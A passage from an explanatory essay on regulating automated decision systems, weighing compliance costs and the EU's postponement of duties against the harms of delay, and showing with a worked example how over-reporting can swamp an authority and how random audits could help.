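The main objection to stricter duties is their cost. The European Union justified its postponement partly by saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance more expensive than expected. A small company that has to guess what a monitoring plan should contain may pay for a lot of paperwork that doesn't protect anybody. But postponing the duties leaves the people affected by errors to bear more of the harm.

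Over-reporting is a separate problem, because an authority that receives more reports than it can investigate can miss real failures. Suppose it can investigate 100 reports a month. With a strict reporting threshold, it receives 100 reports, of which 30 describe real failures, and it finds all 30. With a looser threshold, it receives 1,000 reports, of which 60 describe real failures. If it investigates 100 of the 1,000 at random, it can expect to find only 6. The large number of credit-reporting complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that this is a real risk.

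The looser threshold could still work if each report included the model version, the type of error and the date of the decision, because the authority could then group the reports and investigate the largest unexplained increases. But reports with these details take longer to fill in, and a long form would deter some of the people who are already least likely to report.

Instead of more reports, regulators could also ask for audits, which don't depend on anyone complaining. The 390 random reviews in the earlier audit example would take less than 100 hours at 15 minutes each. None of the duties in the table specifies a minimum number of random reviews.
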